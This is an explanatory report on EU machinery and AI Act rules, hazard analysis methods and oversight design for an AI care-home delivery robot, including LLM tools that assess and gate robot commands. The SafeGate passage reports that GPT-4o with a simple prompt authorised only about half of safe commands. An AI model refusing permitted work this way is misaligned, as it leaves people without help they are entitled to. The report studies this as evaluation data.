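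The care-home supervisor therefore couldn't use this function to steer the robot around a puddle and continue the delivery. The Machinery Regulation treats a person who guides a machine by remote control as a driver, who is subject to different requirements. The robot must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives an order. This fits the earlier conclusion that a remote supervisor can't protect people from fast collisions.

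The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. This prevents a home from running the robot unsupervised to save money, but it may also rule out the routine suggested earlier, in which the robot parks itself after losing its connection. It is unclear whether such a short drive counts as operating, so the manufacturer should settle this with the authorities before designing the routine.

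Annex III does not limit how many robots one person may supervise, but it requires manufacturers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress, including by "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". If a supervisor counts as an operator, which seems likely for someone who starts and stops robots, a job that consists of watching ten video feeds would be hard to justify. The obvious alternative is for the robot to alert the supervisor, but this works only for problems the robot detects.

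### Does limiting intervention conflict with oversight?

Section 1.6.4 of Annex III requires manufacturers to limit the need for "operator intervention" and to make any unavoidable intervention easy and safe. This may seem to conflict with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people be able to intervene in a high-risk system and stop it.

The section's position in the annex suggests that the two don't conflict. It appears under "Maintenance", between the sections on isolating energy sources and cleaning internal parts. In that context, "intervention" most naturally means reaching into a machine to clear, adjust or repair it. Limiting such work makes sense because many of the US deaths described earlier happened during it.

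The heading doesn't fully settle the question, because the wording of 1.6.4 isn't limited to maintenance and the definition of an operator includes people who operate the machine. Even read broadly, though, the section limits the need for people to intervene and leaves them able to do so. Reducing the care-home robot's protective stops from 120 a day to four helps staff check each one properly. The stop button, which other parts of Annex III require, still works.

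Even if a manufacturer satisfies 1.6.4, the home's supervisor may still be out of practice, so the home also needs regular drills.

### When somebody outside the company has to check

Most manufacturers can check their own machines. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts.

Part A includes safety components, and systems built into machines, that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A notified body (an independent organisation that a government has approved for the purpose) must always be involved for these. When the system is built into a machine, the compulsory check covers only that system, not the whole machine.

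Part B includes logic units that perform safety functions and devices that detect people. Their manufacturers can do the assessment themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it, the authorities presume that products that follow it meet the requirements it covers. Without such standards, the manufacturer needs a notified body.

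The care-home robot itself is on neither list. Its laser scanner is in Part B, but if the robot's manufacturer buys the scanner, the scanner's maker is responsible for that assessment. The learned model that plans deliveries doesn't perform a safety function. The manufacturer can therefore assess the robot without any outside check on whether the model recognises very hot tea or a resident who needs thickened drinks.

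If the manufacturer replaced the scanner with a camera and a learned model that detects people, it might need a notified body, depending on what "self-evolving" means. The term clearly covers a model that keeps learning in the care home, but perhaps not one that engineers train once and leave unchanged. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, reports that industry representatives consider the meaning unsettled and expect this to complicate their choice of software design. The distinction matters less for protecting people than it seems, because an unchanging model can also fail to recognise a resident under a blanket.

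The Commission can change the lists. It can put a category of machinery with serious inherent risk in Part A if, for example, existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for that technology. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report from the construction equipment industry, describes a study of accident data for possible revisions to the lists. Such data will probably provide little information about AI robots for some years, because accident records rarely show whether a learned model was in control.

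### When a change makes someone else the manufacturer

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, including the documentation and the conformity assessment. The only exception is for non-professional users who modify their own machine for their own use. The Machinery Regulation's definition includes software changes, but a change counts only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. That hazard or risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

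| Change to the care-home robot | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The home fits a tall rack, and the robot then needs extra weight at the bottom to stay upright | Yes, if the manufacturer didn't plan for the rack |
| The home connects another company's model, which drives so close to people that the robot needs a second scanner and a change to its safety controller | Yes |
| The home connects another company's model, which squeezes paper cups, and staff switch to mugs | Probably not, because the remedy involves no protective device or stability measure |
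| The manufacturer installs an update that it planned | No |

The mug example shows a weakness in the definition. A new model can make scalds more likely without meeting the legal test, because the test is based on remedies that suit moving parts and unstable machines. The home should reassess the risk even if the change doesn't meet the test.

A planned update doesn't free the manufacturer from responsibility. If the manufacturer has reason to believe that a robot it sold doesn't meet the requirements, it must correct, withdraw or recall the robot, and inform the authorities if there is a risk to health or safety.

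### Continuous risk management under the AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life and to review it regularly. They must identify known and foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and consider possible effects on children and other vulnerable groups.

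Article 9 of the AI Act differs from the Machinery Regulation mainly in what it requires after the sale. The Regulation's risk assessment concentrates on what the manufacturer can foresee when the robot goes on the market, although manufacturers also have to test samples and record complaints where the risk justifies it. Article 9 requires providers to use monitoring data from actual use to look for further risks. If residents in 20 homes start leaning on the robot's arm, the provider has to return to its assessment. Article 9 covers fundamental rights, such as privacy, as well as health and safety.

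A manufacturer can use a single risk management process, because Article 9(10) lets a provider that already has to manage risks under another EU law combine that work with what Article 9 requires. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this as adding AI-specific risks to an existing process where necessary. The table of requirements for hot tea in the previous section would suit such a process, because it keeps the lid switch, the supervisor's task and the evidence for both in one record.

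#### Whether the care-home robot is high-risk

The AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if EU law requires outside assessment of the product and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The European Commission proposes to treat Part B machinery, like Part A machinery, as meeting the assessment condition, even when the manufacturer chooses to follow harmonised standards and do its own assessment.

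Any component whose failure endangers people counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. One example in the draft guidelines is an AI system that aims a crop sprayer, which may be meant to save chemicals but could endanger people nearby if it doesn't account for them. By the same reasoning, the care-home robot's planning model is probably a safety component, since its mistakes can scald someone. But the robot isn't on the machinery lists, so the model probably isn't high-risk. A learned system that detects people and triggers a protective stop is much more likely to be high-risk.

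This leaves contextual hazards largely to the general risk assessment. The manufacturer still has to assess the danger of a robot handing over the wrong drink, but the detailed rules on training data, testing and oversight for high-risk AI do not apply.

### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but only a few of its provisions apply to those in Section B, and these do not include Articles 9 or 14.

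The Commission must now add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are laws it adopts under powers granted by the Parliament and the Council. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and will cover only high-risk AI systems.

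*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reports that the Commission has started this process. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft, so manufacturers can't yet design for the exact wording.

#### Overlap or a gap in protection

According to the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers made the change because applying both laws to the same machine might duplicate requirements, and because the specific nature of machinery justified putting the rules in one place. The Omnibus also requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one conformity assessment for an AI safety component and another for the complete machine.

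Ståhl and Romani present the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) objection to the change. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker, with no record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. In their view, the change replaced clear duties with a promise of future ones, and nobody knows how fully the Commission will transfer the original duties. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, so the change created an avoidable risk for workers. They also fear that a narrower definition of a safety component could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking.

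The ETUC is right that overlap alone didn't make the change necessary, because Article 9(10) already allowed one combined process. Its concern about delay is weaker, because the same law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for the products that stayed in Section A. Machinery will fall behind those products only if the Commission misses its deadline. In the meantime, the forklift's braking system will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements on control systems and records from January 2027, and a notified body will have to check it if it counts as self-evolving. In a separate response to an industry paper, the ETUC strongly opposed a request to postpone those outside checks.

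The content of the new requirements matters more than their date. EUROGIP also concludes that their effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain and how they adapt the rules to machines. A useful test for oversight will be whether the acts require manufacturers to show that people can catch the hazards assigned to them, or only to provide a stop button and instructions in the manual.

### The state of the AI standards

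Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that high-risk AI in machinery meets the relevant requirements. Ståhl and Romani accept that this gives some continuity, but point out that a standard can't create a protection the law doesn't require.

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard for the Act was available by October 2026. This standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It can help a company organise its work, but it isn't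 specific to robots or any other sector.

The standards that matter most for a joint assessment are unfinished. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists separate drafts for risk management (prEN 18228) and human oversight (prEN 18229-3). The German standards body DIN (2026) held a public consultation on the risk management draft from 11 September to 11 November. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* describes a process that covers health, safety and fundamental rights throughout an AI system's life.

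The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, as DIN notes, doesn't specify acceptable levels. One manufacturer could accept 0.02 scalds a year per robot and another 0.2, and both could follow the standard. The care home should therefore ask for the scald rate the manufacturer accepted as well as the certificate.

### Robots under other laws

The robot's purpose can change which law applies, even if the hardware stays the same.

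| Robot | Main EU safety rules | Do the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Care-home delivery robot | Machinery Regulation | No |
| Robot for surgery or rehabilitation | Medical devices | Yes, if its AI is high-risk |
| Toy robot | Toys | Yes, if its AI is high-risk |
| Driverless car | Approval of road vehicles | No |
| Robot vacuum cleaner for the home | Electrical or radio equipment | Rarely, because most household AI isn't high-risk |

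Where a more specific EU law covers only some of a machine's risks, the Machinery Regulation still applies to the others. Selling a machine for a new purpose can also change which assessment it needs. For example, the care-home robot may become a medical device if its manufacturer starts selling it to guide patients through rehabilitation exercises.

### What the care home owes its workers

The Machinery Regulation mainly governs how companies design and sell machines. It lets member states set rules to protect people, including workers, who install or use them. The EU's general law on safety at work requires employers to assess risks and to train and consult workers. The manufacturer can't know how many nurses are on the night shift, so the care home has these duties even if the robot has a CE marking.

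Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell workers before using such a system at work. But Article 26 doesn't apply directly to AI in machinery, and it isn't among the rules that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer may therefore have to design a robot that people can supervise, while no equivalent AI rule requires a care home using the robot to provide a competent supervisor. National worker-protection rules may fill part of this gap, but they don't cover residents.

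The Digital Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff about AI. Providers and deployers now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Read literally, the law doesn't apply even this duty to high-risk AI in machinery, because the duty isn't among the few provisions that still cover such AI. A home that relies on nurses to catch wrong drinks should still train them and test whether the training worked.

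### The United States, China and Great Britain

The United States has no general federal law that requires manufacturers to assess a robot's risks before selling it, although medical devices and road vehicles have their own federal regulators. Robot standards are mostly voluntary, and OSHA enforces safety mainly through employers, who must protect their workers from recognised hazards. For a care-home robot, much therefore depends on what the home writes into its contract and on the threat of a lawsuit after an injury.

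China is considering mandatory standards for humanoid robots, as described earlier. These could be more specific than the EU's general requirements, but they might not cover a wheeled care-home robot.

The UK government intends to keep recognising the CE marking on machinery in Great Britain and to introduce measures similar to those in the EU Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer could therefore probably use much of the same assessment in both markets.

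## Methods for finding hazards

The law requires a manufacturer to find its robot's hazards but doesn't prescribe a method. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, noted that the robot standards of the time similarly recommended risk management without guidance on specific techniques. Engineers can choose from several methods, most of them older than AI robots. Each starts from a different description of the robot, such as its parts or its tasks, and tends to miss whatever that description leaves out. The care-home robot handing a cup of tea to a resident illustrates the differences between these methods.

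### Starting from known hazards or broken parts

To use a checklist, assessors compare the robot's tasks with a list of known hazards, such as those in the annexes of ISO 12100. For the handover, they would quickly identify the hot liquid, the moving arm and the gap where the gripper could pinch a finger. Checklists are cheap and require little training, but they miss hazards that aren't listed. For example, a list written for factory robots won't cover residents who need thickened drinks.

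Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. Engineers ask how each part could fail, what would happen next and whether anyone would notice in time. For example, if the gripper's force sensor drifts, the gripper may squeeze a paper cup hard enough to spill the tea. FMEA suits hardware such as grippers, which have a manageable number of parts that mostly fail in familiar ways. But engineers usually consider one failure at a time, and they can miss hazards that occur without any part failing, such as the robot handing ordinary tea to the wrong resident.

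A fault tree starts from one accident and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that all have to occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough. If the causes are independent, engineers multiply the probabilities at an AND gate and, when they are small, add them at an OR gate. Suppose the tea is very hot on 1 trip in 100. A spill happens either because the gripper lets go too early (1 trip in 10,000) or because the resident drops the cup (1 trip in 1,000). The probability of a scald is then:

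0.01 × (0.0001 + 0.001) = 0.000011 per trip

At 40 trips a day, the fault tree gives an estimate of about one scald every six years. It shows that a better gripper would help very little, because residents cause ten out of every eleven spills. But people are more likely to drop a cup that burns their fingers, so the causes aren't independent and the real scald rate is probably higher. A fault tree also can't reveal an accident that nobody thought to put at the top.

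### Starting from what should happen

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), or guideword study, starts from the intended behaviour. Chemical engineers developed it to answer questions such as what would happen if the flow in a pipe reversed. Analysts combine each step of a task with a fixed set of words, called guidewords, and ask what each combination would mean. SHARD, a version for computer-based systems, has five guidewords. The table shows them applied to the handover.

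| Guideword | What goes wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The robot never lets go of the cup | The resident pulls at it and spills the tea |
| Commission | The robot offers tea to someone who didn't ask for it | A resident with swallowing problems drinks it |
| Early | The robot lets go before the resident has a firm grip | The cup falls |
| Late | The robot lets go after the resident has started to lift | The cup jerks upwards |
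| Value | The robot grips too hard | The lid pops off |

Guidewords help people imagine things they wouldn't otherwise consider, but only for the steps somebody has described. If the description leaves out a visitor walking past, people using the guidewords will probably miss the visitor too. The number of combinations of guidewords and conditions also grows quickly. Guiochet's description of a robot helping a patient stand up had nine conditions, such as the robot being in front of the patient, and applying six guidewords to each made 54 combinations for one task.

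A robot can also cause harm when every part works as its designers intended. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Analysts describe what a function does and the situations in which it will operate, then look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that the design can't handle. For a model that detects people, a resident lying under a blanket is a triggering condition. The Cruise accident also fits this pattern of harm without a malfunction, because investigators found no sign that broken hardware or a software fault had contributed.

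The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the analysts know about them. Analysts make the known hazardous situations safer and look for unknown ones through tests and data from real use. They can't directly measure how many remain unknown. Carmakers can search for them over millions of miles of driving, but one care-home robot makes only 14,600 trips a year. A robot manufacturer can sort situations by the same two criteria, even though the standard doesn't cover its product.

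### STPA, worked through on one command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts work out who or what can make the robot act, what information each has, and when each action would be dangerous. The command "resume after a protective stop" is worth analysing because people come close to a stopped robot, as the worker did in the forklift accident at the water bottling company.

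#### The loss, the hazards and the control structure

Analysts begin by naming the loss they want to prevent, here an injury to someone near the robot. They then name the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss, which is a narrower meaning than in ISO 12100. Two hazards matter for this command:

- The robot moves while part of someone's body is in its path.
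- The robot stays where it blocks somebody's way.

Next they draw the control structure, with the care worker and the remote supervisor at the top. Either can order the robot to resume. The order goes to the planner, the learned model that chooses the route and speed. The planner sends a movement request to the safety controller, which unlocks the motors only if its laser scanner detects nothing within 80 centimetres.

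Information flows in the other direction. The motors' sensors measure how the wheels turn, and the safety controller sends its status to the planner and the supervisor's screen. The supervisor also gets camera images, and the care worker can look at the robot directly. Suppose the scanner sweeps a flat plane 20 centimetres above the floor, so it can't detect anything below that height.

#### Unsafe control actions

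STPA has four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the order to resume.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command when it is needed | The care worker and the supervisor each leave it to the other, and the robot goes on blocking a doorway |
| Someone gives the command when it is dangerous | The supervisor orders the robot to resume while a resident who has fallen has an arm on the floor in front of its wheels |
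| Someone gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The care worker orders the robot to resume before helping a resident to step away from it |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The order stays in force after another protective stop, so the robot sets off by itself when the next person moves away |

Analysts check the planner's request and the safety controller's unlocking of the motors for the same four kinds of unsafe control action. For example, the safety controller may unlock the motors too early because the resident has dropped below the scanner's plane, where the scanner cannot detect them.

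#### Causes

The analysts then ask why each unsafe action could happen. For the resident with an arm on the floor, there are several possible causes:

- The supervisor's camera can't see the floor directly in front of the wheels.
- The scanner detects nothing, so the screen displays "path clear", and the supervisor takes this to mean that nobody is there.
- The last few hundred stops were harmless, so the supervisor no longer looks closely.
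- The supervisor assumes that a care worker has checked the floor, but the care worker is in another room.

None of these causes involves a broken part, so an FMEA would probably miss them.

#### The two requirements

The causes lead to one requirement for the safety controller and one for the people.

After a protective stop, the safety controller must keep the motors locked until its sensors, including one that covers the floor around the wheels, have detected nothing for three seconds. Another stop must cancel any earlier order to resume.

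The oversight requirement is that the remote supervisor orders the robot to resume only if live pictures show the whole floor around it. If they don't, or if the robot may have touched someone, a care worker named on the screen checks the floor beside the robot and gives the order.

The supervisor can follow the oversight requirement only if the manufacturer fits cameras that cover the floor. The planner also has to keep the robot far enough from the armchairs that it rarely stops and people keep checking the floor properly. If a dropped napkin keeps the motors locked, the care worker can still move the robot slowly while holding down a button.

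*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out similar requirements for a very different machine. The prototype, MammoBot, has two arms that support patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays, when radiation keeps staff from holding them. After any interruption, the robot must recheck the patient's posture and readiness and its own planned movement before it continues. It must also show at every stage whether the system or the radiographer is responsible for moving on, which addresses the danger of two people each relying on the other.

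### Treating people as controllers

STPA suits a joint assessment of safety and oversight because analysts examine people and machines in the same way. For both the supervisor and the safety controller, they ask what commands each can give, what information each needs and whether that information arrives in time. If the supervisor makes a mistake, analysts look for its causes. In the example, they find a missing camera view and a misleading message, both of which the manufacturer can fix.

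Guiochet objects that describing users as controllers is unclear when people and robots interact, and that STPA doesn't model the scenarios in which they meet. This criticism is fair for residents, since a resident who loses their balance and grabs the robot's arm isn't trying to control anything. Stefanakos and colleagues included patients in their STPA and labelled actions such as moving unexpectedly as "patient errors". The label is unfortunate because a patient who flinches in pain has done nothing wrong, but it led the researchers to ask for easier ways to interrupt the robot. A care home could treat residents as controllers when they give the robot orders, and otherwise as people whose position and condition the other controllers need to know about.

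STPA also doesn't calculate how likely an accident is. It can show that the planner might choose a dangerous route, but not how often a learned model will do so. Because STPA works from a diagram of commands, analysts can easily overlook hazards such as a battery fire or a sharp edge. Feng and colleagues observe that work in the functional-safety tradition, including STPA, has concentrated on hardware and operating software. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes DeepSTPA, an extended version for systems with learned components.

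### What happened when researchers tried the methods

Guiochet's laboratory combined guidewords with diagrams of what each robot and its users do, and tried this on three robots. Two were factory robots with wheels and an arm, much like the care-home robot, and the third was a robotic walking aid for elderly people. One analyst studied each robot, a colleague revised the analysis, and robotics and domain experts checked the results. Each study took less than half a person-month.

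| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations the analyst could interpret | Hazards in the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot in the PHRIENDS project | 1,694 | 768 (45%) | 21 |
| Walking aid | 993 | 297 (30%) | 16 |
| Factory robot in the SAPHARI project | 2,520 | 152 (6%) | 28 |

These figures cover the diagrams of tasks and messages, which the analysts used for all three robots. The share of deviations that the analyst could interpret ranged from 6% to 45%, although Guiochet considers the three projects about equally complex. Some of the difference may come from the analysts, but no two people analysed the same robot independently, so the study can't show how closely they would have agreed.

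For the walking aid, Guiochet compared the results of the guideword study with those of an earlier workshop between a safety analyst and robot experts. The workshop had identified 6 hazards. The guideword study found those 6 and another 10, including the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This is good evidence that a systematic search finds hazards that a discussion misses, but weaker evidence of how many, because the laboratory was testing its own method and the total of 16 can't include hazards that both approaches missed.

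Stefanakos and colleagues looked for hazards in the robot MammoBot with radiographers, engineers, lawyers and people with spinal injuries. They first applied SHARD to an eight-step diagram of the examination, then used STPA to study mistakes by radiographers and patients. The analyses changed all 19 original requirements and added 8. Of these 27 changes and additions, 13 were based on SHARD alone, 7 on STPA alone and 7 on both. The methods therefore seem to complement each other, but the researchers left faults already covered by SHARD out of the STPA, so some of the difference comes from how they divided the work. Many of the hazards involved bad timing or misunderstandings about what the robot was doing. MammoBot is still a prototype, so nobody knows yet whether the requirements prevent injuries.

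A similar combination produced much longer lists in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021). One researcher found 105 hazards from robot errors with SHARD and 41 from user errors with STPA. Because the researcher used each method for a different kind of error, the counts don't show that SHARD is better. Analysts may also count hazards differently, with one listing "the patient falls" once and another listing every way of falling, so the counts can't be compared with Guiochet's 16 to 28 hazards. A second researcher looked for gaps and concluded that the methods could miss pets, relatives and harm that builds up slowly, such as a person becoming dependent after getting too much help. The team suggested adding "periodically" to the guidewords to help find such harm.

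Other researchers have tried STPA on machines that resemble the care-home robot:

- Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2021), in *An STPA safety analysis case study of a collaborative robot application*, studied a heavy-duty arm and gripper on a mobile base.
- *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) covers user errors when a robot hands over medicine.
- Berger, Buysse and colleagues, in *Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios*, used three scenarios from an autonomous factory.

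These studies show that the method can be used on such robots, but not that it finds more hazards than a checklist would. *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues, 2023) reports that practical guidance and real examples were still hard to find. It also stresses the need for precise vocabulary, since people who mean different things by "hazard" will produce different lists.

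Estimates of the effort are just as uncertain. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If "part-time" meant half their hours, the pilot took five person-months, about ten times the effort of one of Guiochet's studies. But Google was analysing the reliability of its services, so the difference is weak evidence of which method is quicker for a robot.

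The evidence comparing these methods is thin. None of the studies measured how well independent analysts agreed, and none checked its list of hazards against later accidents. A manufacturer has good reasons to combine methods but no reliable figure for how many hazards any combination will miss.

### Using language models before deployment: ARGOS

An AI robot that takes spoken instructions has no fixed list of tasks for analysts to work through. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find hazards in many more situations. The system starts from a short description, such as a robot delivering hot soup while a child is playing. It picks out the important elements, here "child" and "delivery", and looks up their physical properties in a rule base written by experts. The entry for a child includes the ability to accelerate sideways at more than 2 metres per second squared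 within 0.3 seconds.

The language model then works out how the properties could combine to cause harm. In the soup example, the child runs in front of the robot, the robot brakes hard, and soup spills on the child. Next, the model receives relevant parts of ISO 13482 and a list of what the robot can do, and writes a safety requirement. Here it proposes limiting how hard the robot brakes when carrying something hot.

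The same conflict between braking and spilling arose with the care-home robot's tea, so ARGOS can find hazards that matter. An engineer still has to finish the requirement, because a robot that brakes more gently also has to start braking earlier.

Chen and colleagues expanded 48 descriptions into 365 hazard scenarios. Another language model scored them from 1 to 10 for how well they revealed rare or hidden risks. ARGOS, which combines a language model with a rule base, averaged 8.2, compared with 6.7 for the same model without the rule base. Three human reviewers then scored a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method produced each one. They gave ARGOS 7.3 and the unaided model 6.4. A version that reasoned step by step without the rule base got only 5.3 because its scenarios were repetitive. For one hot-water delivery, it listed the risk of slipping six times.

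The researchers don't report how closely the three reviewers agreed. A high score also doesn't show how many real hazards ARGOS missed. The rule base can supply only properties the experts thought of. The instructions also forbid the model to introduce objects that the description doesn't mention or clearly imply. This restriction keeps the scenarios realistic, but a walking frame that nobody mentioned will probably never appear in one. The tests used DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o, which are old by late-2026 standards, so a newer model might need the rule base less. Chen and colleagues intend ARGOS to help experts, who would still make the decisions.

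### Checking commands at run time: SafeGate

Analysis before deployment can't cover every request a resident will make. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which checks each command when the robot receives it. A language model looks for four categories of hazard at three levels: the task alone, the task in its surroundings, and the task for a particular person. The table shows the 12 combinations for the command "Take Mary her tea".

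| Level | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hot tea can scald | An unexpected delivery can startle someone | The cup may be too full to carry | Tea left on a table stays hot |
| Surroundings | The corridor floor is wet | Another resident is asleep nearby | Steam fogs the camera | A visiting child can reach the table |
| Person | Mary has a weak grip | Mary is afraid of the robot | The robot can't tell which of two Marys is meant | Mary needs thickened drinks |

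SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template, written in advance by people, that lists conditions for preventing it. Following fixed rules, the system rejects a command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, and asks a person if important information is missing or no template fits. Otherwise it authorises the command with a "contract". For the tea, the contract might require that the lid stay on throughout the trip, that Mary have a firm grip before the robot lets go, and that the robot stop if the cup tips. Software checks the robot's plan against the contract before the robot moves, then monitors the conditions before and after each action.

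The rules always give the same decision for the same hazard report, which makes them easier to test than a language model. But the report can be wrong. If the model doesn't recognise that Mary's swallowing problems matter, it will leave that hazard out of the report, and the rules won't be applied to it.

Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on their own benchmark of 230 commands. SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones. Two earlier safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard, authorised 26% and 39% of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o with a simple prompt also authorised no unsafe commands, but it authorised only 51.8% of the safe ones.

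SafeGate did worse with ambiguous commands, asking for clarification in only 28.3% of cases, while GPT-4o alone asked in 91.3%. This is a serious weakness in a care home, where an unclear request may involve somebody's medicine. SafeGate's perfect score on 100 unsafe commands also doesn't rule out a small error rate, because a system that wrongly authorised 3% of such commands would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 100. SafeGate blocked all 30 tasks in a simulator too, but every task was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have done equally well. The researchers describe trials on a real robot but give no success rates.

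Two parts of the design would need to change for a care home. When no template fits, SafeGate prompts the user to create one, but a night nurse shouldn't have to write safety rules while a resident waits for tea. The request should go to the care manager or the manufacturer, and the robot should refuse the task until one of them responds. SafeGate also halts at once when a condition fails and then rejects all further actions, which isn't safe enough for a robot holding hot tea in a doorway.

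People can correct a requirement from ARGOS before anyone builds the robot, while the manufacturer can still add a sensor or change the gripper. SafeGate checks commands at run time, so it can respond to a request nobody foresaw, but it has to work with the existing hardware, and a hazard it misses can reach a resident within seconds. A manufacturer could connect the two by sending the analysts every command that SafeGate rejects or can't classify.

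### Choosing methods, and what a small care home can do

No method covers every kind of hazard, so the choice depends on which hazards the assessors are looking for and how much of the design exists.

| Kind of hazard | Suitable method | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Hot surfaces, sharp edges, batteries | Checklist | Early design, installation and disposal |
| A part that breaks or wears out | FMEA | Hardware design and maintenance planning |
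| Several failures that combine into one known accident | Fault tree | Once the design is detailed enough to estimate probabilities |
| A step that happens early, late or wrongly | Guidewords | From the first description of a task, and again when the task changes |
| A working model that can't handle a situation | The questions in ISO 21448 | Data collection, testing and model updates |
| Poor coordination between people and automation | STPA | From concept onwards, and whenever roles or commands change |
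| An unfamiliar spoken request | Language-model analysis, then a run-time check | Before deployment, and during use |

A care home can't carry out an FMEA of a gripper it didn't design and shouldn't try to, but it can ask which methods the manufacturer used, who took part and which hazards the manufacturer left for the home to control. The home can then concentrate on the building and the people in it, which its own staff know best.

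A care manager, a night-shift nurse, a cleaner and a resident or relative could make a useful start in an afternoon. They could describe ten common tasks and apply the five SHARD guidewords to each, which takes 100 minutes at two minutes per question. They could then apply STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action to the three commands staff use most around a stopped robot: stop, resume and release the brakes. That adds only 12 questions. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024) explains the method step by step in 43 pages, with an example from autonomous work machines.

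The home can also get a rough idea of what it has missed by having two people make their lists separately before they compare them. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations:

estimated total = (hazards on list A × hazards on list B) ÷ hazards on both lists

If the nurse lists 12 hazards, the cleaner lists 10 and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are probably missing. The real total is likely to be higher, because the calculation assumes that every hazard is equally easy to notice, and both people will tend to overlook the same difficult ones. A small overlap is a good reason to bring in a third person, preferably someone who sees the robot at a different time of day.

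## Testing, the written record and review after deployment

After the assessors list the hazards and choose protective measures, someone has to show that the measures work. For rare injuries, this takes much more testing than most manufacturers can do before they sell a robot.

### How long a test has to run

Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that the robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours. If the true rate is r injuries per hour and injuries occur independently, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n hours without an injury, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that:

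rate < 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, if every sample in a test passes, the failure rate is probably below three divided by the number of samples. Jose (2017), in *Rules of Three and Five*, gives the example of 30 samples that all pass, which show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. To show that a robot's injury rate is probably below one in 100,000 hours, the manufacturer needs 300,000 hours of testing without an injury. Fifty robots, each working 12 hours a day, would take 500 days to complete that testing.

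A robot can meet the target and still fail this test. A robot that injures one person in 200,000 hours is twice as safe as the target, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 hours without an injury. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to be about 28 times as safe as the target. One injury during the test doesn't prove that the robot misses the target, but it raises the upper limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the fleet would have to run for about 790 days in total, without a second injury, to show that the robot meets the target.

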